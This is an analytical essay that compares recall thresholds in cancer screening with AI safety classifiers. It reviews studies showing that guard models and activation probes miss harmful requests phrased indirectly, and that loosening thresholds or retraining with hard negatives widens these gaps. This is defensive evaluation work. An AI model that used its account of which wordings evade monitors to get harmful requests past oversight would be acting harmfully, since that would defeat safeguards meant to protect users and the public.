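Dutch radiologists call back unusually few of the women screened, and for years they called back only about 1%. A 2005 simulation found that calling back more women could detect many more cancers, with the benefit levelling off at a recall rate between 2% and 3%. Advisers then recommended a rate of about 2%.

van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, checked that choice in ordinary practice. They asked 21 radiologists to score their suspicion of each mammogram as they read it, collected 40,829 readings, and later looked up which women had developed cancer within two years. Individual radiologists marked 2.26% of mammograms as abnormal. Lowering this by one percentage point would lose 0.65 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while raising it by one point would gain 0.29.

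Thus about one in 15 of the least suspicious mammograms that radiologists now flag shows a cancer, compared with about one in 34 of the most suspicious ones that they now pass. Each further reduction in recalls leads to more missed cancers per false alarm avoided. Van der Waal and colleagues do not divide the cancers by type, so their study cannot show whether the missed cancers would be mild.

Recalling fewer people may delay the detection of calcifications, tiny mineral deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer* reports that radiologists at a Dutch centre with a low recall rate could potentially have caught 54.5% of cancer-related calcifications earlier. But the data come from that centre alone and can't show how many of those delays a higher recall rate would have prevented.

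A screening programme can call back fewer women without finding fewer cancers. The *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* study found that the call-back rate for repeat screenings fell by an average of 5.0% a year between 2002 and 2016, while the detection rate stayed flat. Sensitivity held steady overall but declined slightly for first screenings. About a tenth of the interval cancers after screenings in 2014 were in women whom radiologists had called back and then wrongly cleared, so cancers were also missed at the second check.

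Interval cancers are the usual evidence of harm in breast screening, but most of them do not result from a high threshold. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that they make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They still saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%), either because the tumour had grown since or because mammography could not show it.

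If a looser screen passes a fast-growing visible tumour, it may well surface before the next screening, while a slow-growing one will often still be there for the radiologist to find. Counting interval cancers, those found between screenings, therefore captures the more dangerous misses but leaves out many mild ones. The count is a reasonable measure of harm, but it doesn't describe the typical newly missed cancer well.

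### AI support and interval cancers

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists still read the mammograms that scored 10, but only one read the rest. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

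The trial's main result came in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly ruled out the increase of 20% or more that the trial was designed to test for. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

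| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Not of the slow-growing luminal A type | 43 | 59 |

The rows overlap, since a large tumour can also be invasive. All three differences favour AI, so there is no sign that it reduced mild misses but increased dangerous ones. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. If AI made no difference, 102 cancers would split at least as unevenly as 43 and 59 about one time in seven.

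MASAI shows that a screening programme can remove much of its second reading without an evident rise in dangerous misses, at least when a good model selects the cases that still get one. It does not show what happens when a programme reduces false alarms, because the false-alarm rate didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis in which radiologists recalled slightly more women with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%).

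A newer version of the same AI improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, went from 45.0% to 44.5%. Similarly, an AI company that tests a new guard model only on requests its old one caught could see an improvement without learning anything about the requests both models miss.

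### How far the comparison with AI filters holds

Raising a clinic's cut-off does not change a tumour's appearance, so the score distributions in the PSA table would stay the same. But loosening a safety filter might shift the score distributions of harmful requests, because people who want harmful answers can look for wording that the looser filter passes.

Screening also gives patients another chance. A slow-growing lung tumour that Lung-RADS passes this year may be large enough to flag next year, in which case the miss delays the diagnosis. This depends on people returning, and in one American study only 42.6% followed the recommended steps after a positive scan. An AI system can't take back an answer once the user has it. The closest equivalent to a second screening exists only for harm that takes many requests, such as a long project to build a weapon, because the filter can flag a later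 request.

Doctors eventually learn about many missed cancers because cancer registries record diagnoses from every hospital. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme* (Fracheboud, de Koning and colleagues, 1999) linked the records of 840,000 screened women to regional registries and found 1,527 interval cancers. Without such links, a programme can count only the people it flagged. Pinsky made this point about the American lung screening registries, which would show positive scans but not missed cancers. AI companies are mostly in that position, since no registry connects a crime or a poisoning to the AI answer that contributed to it.

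AI companies can count misses more easily than doctors can, though. The prevention trial had to ask thousands of apparently healthy men to undergo a biopsy. A company that keeps its traffic can label a random sample of passed requests without hurting anyone, and can run all the stored traffic through a new classifier before deploying it. This would avoid most verification bias in counting misses. The company still wouldn't know what the newly passed requests would lead to, just as Pinsky and colleagues knew which cancers a new rule would miss but not how the delay in diagnosis would affect patients.

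Safety classifiers also have an equivalent of overdiagnosis. A request may meet the written definition of harmful even though the user is only curious or could find the answer in any library. If the newly missed requests are mostly like this, the fall in the classifier's recall overstates the added risk. But to show this, the company needs evidence from the requests themselves, just as doctors need evidence from a biopsy.

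The PSA table is also a reason to be careful about loosening a filter more than once. A filter that blocks almost everything on a subject is like a PSA cut-off of 1.1, and loosening it once may release mostly mild cases. If that goes well, the company may be tempted to loosen it again, but the second step starts from a higher threshold, where the cases it releases can be much more dangerous. The company therefore has to measure their severity again. For AI filters, even the first step is less certain to be mild, because PSA tends to be higher in men with aggressive tumours, while a guard model's score may not rise with the harm a request could do.

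## Harmful requests in indirect wording

A guard model's score depends partly on how openly a request states its aim, so raising the threshold lets through many harmful requests in mild or roundabout wording. The main model is also less likely to refuse these requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this by rewording the same harmful requests to be milder and blunter and recording what the main model and its monitors did.

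### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model write two more versions of each, so that every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The indirect version only implies the aim, for instance through a hypothetical or a story. The direct version names the act in neutral words, and the blunt version states both the act and the malicious purpose. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing and that each was clearly more explicit than the last.

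The main model, Gemma-4-31B, received every version eight times, and a version counted as answered if the model helped at least once. It answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. This section calls these "wording-dependent requests".

Indirectly worded requests might get less harmful answers, so Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 wording-dependent requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators read 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

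### What the monitors caught

Karne then ran four guard models and three probes on the same requests. Latent Guard, one of the probes, compares the main model's activations with its average activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones. Each monitor's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

| Monitor | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Recall, indirect and refused | Recall, indirect and answered | Passed, of 344 |
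|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

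Every monitor caught more of the indirect requests that the main model refused than of those it answered. The ratio ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3. Catching a request that the main model would refuse anyway adds no protection, so overall recall overstates how much protection a monitor adds. For example, Llama Guard 3 flags 94% of blunt requests, but Gemma answers almost none of those.

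The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the main model might simply be answering the milder ones. To check this, Karne sorted the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guard models, recall in every category was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. This problem doesn't affect the drop in flags from blunt to indirect wording, which was measured on versions of the same 647 requests.

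Adding a second monitor barely helped. Karne tried all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. Thresholds were reset so that each pair flagged at most 1% of ordinary prompts. No pair beat the best single monitor. In fifteen pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Averaging the two monitors' scores produced an improvement for only one pair, which let through 133 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor.

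### What a stricter false-alarm limit releases

Karne also reset each monitor's threshold to meet several limits on false alarms, from 0.1% to 10% of ordinary prompts. A stricter limit requires a higher threshold, so the results show how many more harmful requests each monitor would miss if its owner loosened it. The table shows how many of the 344 wording-dependent requests each monitor let through.

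| Monitor | 10% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit | Newly missed, 10% to 1% | Newly missed, 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 272 | 321 | 338 | 49 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 85 | 245 | 344 | 160 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 39 | 177 | 298 | 138 | 121 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 162 | 323 | 54 | 161 |
| Linear probe | 107 | 270 | 338 | 163 | 68 |
| Attention probe | 93 | 259 | 337 | 166 | 78 |
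| Latent Guard | 170 | 261 | 320 | 91 | 59 |

The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less reliable. At the 10% limit it flagged only 7.2% of ordinary prompts, and its scores are so close to 1 that 17 to 25% of its verdicts changed between identical runs. At the 1% limit it passed 162 requests in this test, but 153 when a majority vote of three runs decided each verdict.

Lowering the false-alarm limit from 10% to 1% avoids 900 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary prompts, but Qwen3Guard and the two trained probes each newly miss nearly half of the wording-dependent requests. Llama Guard 3 newly misses only 49 because it already missed 272 at the 10% limit.

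Each time the false-alarm limit is lowered, Qwen3Guard misses more harmful requests for each false alarm it avoids. It misses 18 more requests when the limit goes from 10% to 5%, another 61 from 5% to 2%, and another 81 from 2% to 1%. In this sample, the first step avoids about 28 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary prompts for each additional request missed, and the last avoids about one. PSA cut-offs showed the same pattern.

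These misses are concentrated among softly worded requests. Tightening the limit from 10% to 1% made Qwen3Guard release 47% of the wording-dependent requests but at most about 1% of the blunt ones, since it still flags 99% of those. WildGuard and the attention probe also flag 99% of blunt requests at the 1% limit, and the same change made them release 40% and 48% of the wording-dependent ones, respectively. At the 0.1% limit, Qwen3Guard passes all 344 wording-dependent requests, so raising its threshold further could add misses only among other requests, including blunt ones.

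Among indirect requests, though, the main model answers only a slightly larger share of the newly missed ones than of the whole group. For the activation score that Latent Guard uses, Karne reports that when the limit goes from 10% to 1%, the share of requests above the threshold falls from 86% to 66% for those the main model refuses and from 50% to 24% for those it answers. About 61 refused requests and 88 answered ones are therefore newly missed. Answered requests make up 59% of the newly missed and 53% of all indirect requests, a lift of only 1.1. The 88 answered requests raise residual risk, while the other 61 add to it only if the main model stops refusing them.

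The results also depend on which harmless prompts an owner uses to set the threshold. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations, the thresholds set on WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts. Reducing this to 1% required higher thresholds, at which Qwen3Guard passed 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245.

### Explicit wording as a shortcut

Karne's explanation is that both the monitors and the main model treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it often accompanies the right answer but isn't what makes it right. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that widely used safety test sets rely too much on overtly harmful wording. Only 14 of Karne's 647 original requests were indirect. If training data is similar, it contains few indirect requests labeled harmful, which may encourage guard models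 to use the shortcut. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports misses of this kind for another guard model, including requests inside long fictional stories and harm implied without explicit keywords.

To test the explanation, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, a method called steering. Karne first computed the average change in activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests, then added this shift to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests from the other half, leaving the text unchanged. The main model had answered these requests, and Qwen3Guard normally flagged 26% of them. It flagged 57% with a fifth of the shift, 91% with half of it and 100% with all of it. Random shifts of the same size left the rate at 26 to 28%.

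The shift might have worked by making the requests look more harmful, not just more explicit. To test this, Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along the guard's main internal measure of harm, and the shift still raised the flag rate to 85%. A shift computed from harmless prompts in indirect and blunt wording raised it to 96%. These results support the explanation that explicitness matters, but they come from one guard model, and other parts of its activations may also carry information about harm.

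The main model's activations follow the same pattern. Karne used them to score how harmful each request appeared, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Indirect requests averaged 1.2 when the model answered them and 3.1 when it refused. Latent Guard's threshold is 2.1, so it mostly flags requests the model would refuse anyway.

Probes can also make the same mistakes as the main model because of when they read its activations. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models on reworded prompts, taking activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the reply. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the main model refused. The models' own refusals stopped 32% of the harmful prompts, while one monitor, Latent Guard, caught 23% at the end of the request and 44%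 just before the reply. But just before the reply, the activations largely reflect the model's decision to refuse, so a probe that reads them repeats many of the mistakes in that decision.

Some of the gain from 32% to 44% also comes from Mishra and colleagues counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. When they audited 135 such answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that used no stock phrase. Karne's labels are less prone to this error because a language model judged each whole reply.

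At least one monitor misses fewer of the same harmful prompts as the main models. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that judges a request against a written definition of harm. It caught 92% of the harmful prompts that the main models refused and 52% of those they answered. Latent Guard, reading just before the reply, caught 94% of the refused prompts and 18% of the answered ones.

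Lowering the threshold catches indirectly worded harmful requests only if the monitor still ranks them above harmless content. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged just 11% of persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it flagged, but it ranked the framed versions almost as well as the plain ones, so a lower threshold could catch many of them. In Karne's test, the same guard ranked an indirect request above an ordinary prompt only 70% of the time, and even a 10% limit left most of the wording-dependent requests unflagged.

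### Retraining on every wording

Karne next tried to train Qwen3Guard not to use the shortcut, with 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing. When the test requests were worded indirectly, the main model answered 105 of them. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. The table also shows false alarms on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, and average recall on 24 outside test sets.

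| Training data | Recall, indirect and answered | False alarms, indirect harmless prompts | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
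| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall on answered indirect requests from 24% to 98%. But most of the indirectly worded training examples were labeled harmful, and the guard now flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data cut this to 1.1% and kept most of the gain in recall.

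False alarms on alarming words remained much higher than before. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, harmless training examples chosen because they look harmful. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. For the guard trained on the original wording, this reduced false alarms on XSTest by about four points, but recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, a net loss of about 41 of the 105 requests.

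The damage was harder to see in the guard trained on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Adding the hard negatives left recall on Karne's own test requests at 91%, so an owner who tested only on requests like the training data would have missed the problem. Recall on the outside sets fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the gain over the original guard. The loss was concentrated in some kinds of wording. Recall fell by 33 points on requests framed with persuasive arguments, to 3.5%, below the original guard's 8%, and by 26 points on jailbreaks and similar prompts. The benefit was a drop of about one point in false alarms on XSTest.

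OR-Bench prompts are harmless requests near sensitive subjects, often worded indirectly. People also use indirect wording in persuasive requests and many jailbreaks. The guard had learned to treat that style as a sign of safety, whether or not the request was harmful. Karne concludes that any style that appears under only one label in the training data can become a shortcut.

Guard models that read answers can have a similar problem. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two common training sets, answers to harmful prompts were almost always labeled harmless if they contained a refusal phrase. Inserting such a phrase into a harmful answer could change a guard's verdict to harmless.

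Hard negatives may also fail to reduce false alarms on other kinds of harmless prompts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested them on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text an AI system processes. The benefit of training on one curated collection did not carry over to difficult harmless prompts from other sources, even with up to 419 examples. Mishra and colleagues found that training probes partly on over-refusal data moved the false alarms to harmless prompts with different wording. When they set the threshold using harmless prompts with alarming words, one probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wording, while the main model refused 4% of them.

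Karne had more success with matched negatives, which were harmless requests that contained alarming words, written in all three wordings. Training also included a distillation penalty that kept the guard's verdicts on harmless prompts close to the original ones. This cut false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, still about 12 times the original guard's rate. Recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

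Retraining on all three wordings works best on requests like those in the training data. With false alarms limited to 0.5%, the guard trained on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings caught 81% of the answered indirect requests, more than the original guard caught even at a 10% limit. But on the outside sets, the retrained guard caught 47% at the 0.5% limit, while the original caught 65% at the 10% limit. When Karne repeated the main experiments on Llama Guard 3, the gains were similar but false alarms were higher, at 30% on XSTest before the matched negatives and distillation and 13% after.

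### Guards on robot instructions

A missed request matters more when the main model can't refuse. Karne and Balaji (2026) tested this in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* with π0.5, a model that turns instructions and camera images into robot movements. They gave it five ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation and attached harmful reasons in three wordings. The indirect wording hinted at the harm, the direct wording stated the result as a fact, and the blunt wording announced the intention. The robot completed the task in 95 to 97% of runs with each wording.

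Three guard models with thresholds set on ordinary chat prompts flagged 92 to 98% of the blunt instructions and 0 to 6% of the indirect ones. Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot carried out the harmful task without a flag, both when the thresholds flagged seven of the 71 harmless instructions (9.9%) and when they flagged one (1.4%).

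| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13% to 58% | 6% to 46% | 0% to 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% to 75% | 11% to 19% | 0% to 3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 33% to 90% | 0% to 85% | 0% to 0% |

Almost all the added misses were again in softer wording. Qwen3Guard's misses rose more for direct instructions than for indirect ones, probably because it was already missing a third of the indirect ones at the 9.9% limit. The exact figures are very uncertain because the stricter threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless instructions. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3Guard's 85% is 5% to 98%.

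Human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the indirect instructions. Karne and Balaji take this as evidence that the guards' misses are mostly failures rather than fair readings of ambiguous text. But the annotators also saw harmful intent in 10% of the harmless controls. When WildGuard flagged about 10% of the controls, it flagged at least 82% of the runs with indirect instructions. Much of the gap between the annotators and WildGuard may therefore come from the strict limit on WildGuard's false alarms.

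### Constructed rewrites and real traffic

Karne's results depend heavily on language models. Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the new versions, helped check them and labelled most of the main model's replies. Two human annotators reviewed 100 sets of three versions and judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them. They ranked the indirect version as least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but matched the full intended order in only 38% and 33%. The contrast between indirect wording and the rest is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt wording. The indirect versions were also the longest, at a median of 46 tokens compared with 20 and 32 for the other two, so length might account for some of the difference in scores.

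The size of the gap also depends on the main model. Karne repeated the guard-model tests with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The guards' recall on refused requests was then 1.0 to 3.4 times their recall on answered ones. The ratio of 1.0 was for gpt-oss-safeguard, so its gap on indirect requests disappeared. Even so, the best guard let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only when they were worded more softly. Both main models are open-weight, and all the requests were single messages in English. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found a similar weakness in longer simulated conversations about mental health, where models enabled more harm and offered fewer safety interventions when the user's wording was implicit.

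The experiment provides little evidence about the most dangerous subjects because the model that wrote versions of the requests refused 29 of them, mostly about biology, and Karne left those out.

Indirect requests could make up most of the newly missed cases even if they are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmful requests behave like Karne's wording-dependent ones and the other 950 are blunt. If Qwen3Guard's owner lowers the false-alarm limit from 10% to 1%, the classifier will newly miss about 23 of the 50 and at most about 10 of the 950. Overall recall would fall by only about three points, but two thirds or more of the newly missed requests would be indirect.

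Some people who misuse chatbots avoid stating their aims, but nobody has published a good estimate of how common such requests are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers whose openly malicious requests its models refused. They generally asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code instead, and probably put them to harmful use elsewhere. The report covers only accounts that OpenAI caught, so it can't show what share of harmful traffic looks like this.

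Those requests also differ from Karne's. A careful reader can tell the purpose of an indirect request, but a request to translate a text or modify some code may show no sign of harm. Retraining a guard on softer wording would not help with such requests. OpenAI looks for them through patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each one alone.

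## Differences between kinds of harm

A guard model tends to score some kinds of harm lower than others, just as it scores indirect requests lower than blunt ones. With a single threshold for every kind of harm, it therefore misses some kinds more often than others.

### Recall for 14 kinds of harm

Ovalle and colleagues measured this for Iris on 1,479 harmful requests and 1,040 harmful responses. They set separate thresholds for requests and responses so that each flagged 5% of harmless items.

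| Kind of harm | Recall, requests | Requests missed | Recall, responses | Responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 61 | 91.7% | 10 |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 73.3% | 24 | 94.9% | 4 |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 23 | 95.2% | 3 |
| Self-harm | 75.3% | 23 | 93.2% | 5 |
| Cyber offence | 76.3% | 22 | 97.3% | 2 |
| Illegal activities | 76.4% | 26 | 90.0% | 8 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 76.6% | 22 | 95.8% | 2 |
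| Violence | 77.1% | 22 | 86.2% | 8 |
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 24 | 87.6% | 12 |
| Hate and harassment | 85.0% | 17 | 94.9% | 3 |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 13 | 98.1% | 1 |
| Privacy | 86.6% | 15 | 95.4% | 3 |
| Fraud | 87.5% | 11 | 100% | 0 |
| Coercive control | 88.3% | 14 | 89.5% | 10 |
| All | 78.6% | 317 | 93.2% | 71 |

Chemical weapons make up 10.6% of the harmful requests and 19.2% of the missed ones, a lift of 1.8. If Iris had the same true recall for every kind of request, chance would produce differences this large less than once in a million tests. The differences for responses are less certain, because chance would produce differences this large about 3% of the time and only one kind of harm has more than ten missed responses.

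Recall can be low for requests about one kind of harm without being low for responses about it. Iris catches 91.7% of harmful responses about chemical weapons, which is close to its average. Violence has the lowest recall among responses but is near the average among requests.

Guards also differ in which kinds of harm they miss. For non-sexual child safety, Iris caught 94.9% of harmful responses, while no other guard in the comparison caught more than 43%. For chemical weapons requests, three other guards tied for the best result at 65.6%, slightly above Iris, so these requests may be hard for any guard.

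### Low recall and lost recall

These figures show what Iris misses at one threshold, not what it would newly miss if its owner raised the threshold. Iris catches 88.6% of harmful requests at a 10% false-alarm limit, so lowering the limit to 5% would make it miss 148 more. Ovalle and colleagues report recall by category only at the 5% limit, so the categories of those 148 are unknown. Iris might already miss all 61 of the chemical weapons requests at the 10% limit, and then none of the new misses would be about chemical weapons. But all 61 could also be new misses, which would make them 41% of the 148, a lift of 3.9.

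Most published tables have this limitation, but one benchmark, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), includes a strict and a loose version of the same guard, NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive and Aegis Permissive. *POLY-GUARD* tested 19 guard models on synthetic examples written to break rules from more than 150 safety policies. Recall varied widely between subjects for most guards. For Instagram's rules, the average F1 across the guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

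| Source of the rules | Recall, Defensive | Recall, Permissive | Fall in points | Share of correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | 81.6% | 45.7% | 35.9 | 44% |
| Finance | 60.9% | 32.0% | 28.9 | 47% |
| Education | 55.1% | 29.9% | 25.2 | 46% |
| Messaging and posting | 70.6% | 48.6% | 22.0 | 31% |
| Streaming | 70.7% | 48.8% | 21.9 | 31% |
| Legal practice | 36.2% | 15.5% | 20.7 | 57% |
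| Human resources, customer-facing firms | 67.9% | 47.3% | 20.6 | 30% |
| Online communities | 77.9% | 57.5% | 20.4 | 26% |
| Human resources, service firms | 74.4% | 55.2% | 19.2 | 26% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.8% | 64.1% | 16.7 | 21% |
| Code generation | 56.1% | 39.6% | 16.5 | 29% |
| EU AI Act | 62.4% | 48.6% | 13.8 | 22% |

The Permissive version has lower recall in every row, but the size of the drop varies. If each row had the same number of harmful examples, lift would range from 0.6 for the EU AI Act to 1.6 for GDPR. GDPR had the highest recall under the Defensive version and lost the most. Legal practice started with the lowest recall, and its drop was slightly below the average of 21.8 points. An owner who looked only at the Permissive column would see that legal practice has the lowest recall, but not that the switch added more misses under GDPR.

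Legal practice lost the largest share of its correct flags because the Defensive version caught so few violations there. This share measures how much of the earlier protection is gone, but the number of additional harmful requests that get through depends on the fall in percentage points.

Retraining can change recall even more selectively. Between the second and fourth versions of Meta's Llama Guard, recall under GDPR fell from 60.2% to 3.4%, while recall for messaging and posting rose from 36.3% to 54.8%. Kang and colleagues also found that average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth. Meta may not have been trying to loosen the guard, but the results show how average performance can improve despite a large loss in one area.

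### Severe and mild harms under attack

Uneven misses matter less if most of them are mild. Kang and colleagues found some evidence that they are when they attacked five of the strongest guards. They took harmful examples that all five had flagged and added text designed to make a guard pass them. Among examples based on the EU AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often for practices that the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation, than for less strictly regulated ones, such as insurance bias. WildGuard passed almost none of the banned practices, although the attacks got 31.5% of all the EU AI Act examples past it. They got between 55.9% and 78.1% past the other four guards.

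If this pattern holds more widely, the average miss under attack does less harm than the average harmful request, so counting misses overstates residual risk. But if severe and mild requests are equally common and a severe one does 100 times as much harm, severe misses still account for most of the residual risk unless the guard misses severe requests less than a hundredth as often as mild ones.

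The experiment is only indirect evidence about loosening a classifier, because an attack changes the text and therefore its score, while raising the threshold doesn't change any scores. Kang and colleagues suggest that severe cases resist attack because their meaning is clearer. If clearer meaning also gives them higher scores, a small rise in the threshold would let few of them through, though a larger one could let through many. The experiment also excluded every example that any of the five guards had missed, which probably removed many borderline cases.

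The pattern may not extend to other subjects either. It comes from one set of rules, and a practice can be illegal even if a single answer about it isn't especially dangerous. In the Iris results, when no attack was used, the guard's recall was lowest on requests about chemical weapons, one of the most dangerous subjects on the list.

### Guards trained on harmless examples

Owners might retrain a guard on ordinary material from their own field. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used an extreme version of this to test whether a guard's safety judgments stay intact. It trained three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Nothing in these examples encouraged the guards to keep flagging harmful requests.

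They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for phrases that signal a refusal. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% for Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

The study reports no recall or false-alarm rates. Refusal phrases are a poor substitute because a guard model is meant to label requests rather than decline them. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt harmful requests, so the 5% refusal rate in this study can't be close to its recall.

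Granite Guardian seems to have failed across all kinds of harm. After training, none of its outputs refused or gave harmful help, and the measured distance between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. The effect on users would depend on how the surrounding system handles an unreadable verdict. If the system lets the request through, the guard catches no harmful requests of any kind, and if it blocks the request, every harmless request is a false alarm. Exact zeros could also come from a training run that broke down numerically, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary retraining.

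For WildGuard, Hossain and colleagues also ran prompts from four public test sets and had Llama Guard 3 judge the output. The share judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. In their table, it rose in 11 of 22 categories (they give 14 in the text), stayed the same in nine and fell in two. The largest rise was in malware and hacking, from 10% to 40%.

The percentages imply that each category had only 10 or 16 prompts, so that rise is three prompts. Across the 11 categories that worsened, the rises total 20 prompts. If 20 prompts were scattered at random, one or two categories would typically get three or more, and in the study three categories did. The loss could therefore be spread widely across categories, though a test this small could easily miss some concentration.

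Hossain and colleagues suggest that training did the most damage where WildGuard was already weaker, but their table gives little support for this. The harmful share rose in four of the six categories that started at zero and in seven of the other 16.

Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes to the parts of the activations that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This restored Granite Guardian's refusal rate to 75% and cut WildGuard's harmful share to 3.6%, below its starting level. But WildGuard's harmful share for physical harm rose from zero to 10%, or one prompt in ten. They attribute this to the 38 harmful prompts used to calculate the penalty, which covered physical harm poorly. An owner who uses this method to protect old flags should calculate the penalty from prompts that cover every kind of harm that matters.

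### Changes in a model's own refusals

The main model's refusals also vary by kind of harm, and they determine how much a classifier's misses matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and compares that model with earlier ones. Anthropic tested the models without its production classifiers, on requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, both without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation).

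| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, all areas | 2.91% | 5.33% |
| Harmful responses, disordered eating | 2.12% | 4.31% |
| Harmful responses, suicide and self-harm | 0.33% | 0.70% |
| Harmful responses, child safety | 0% | 0.10% |
| Harmless requests refused, all areas | 0.03% | 0% |

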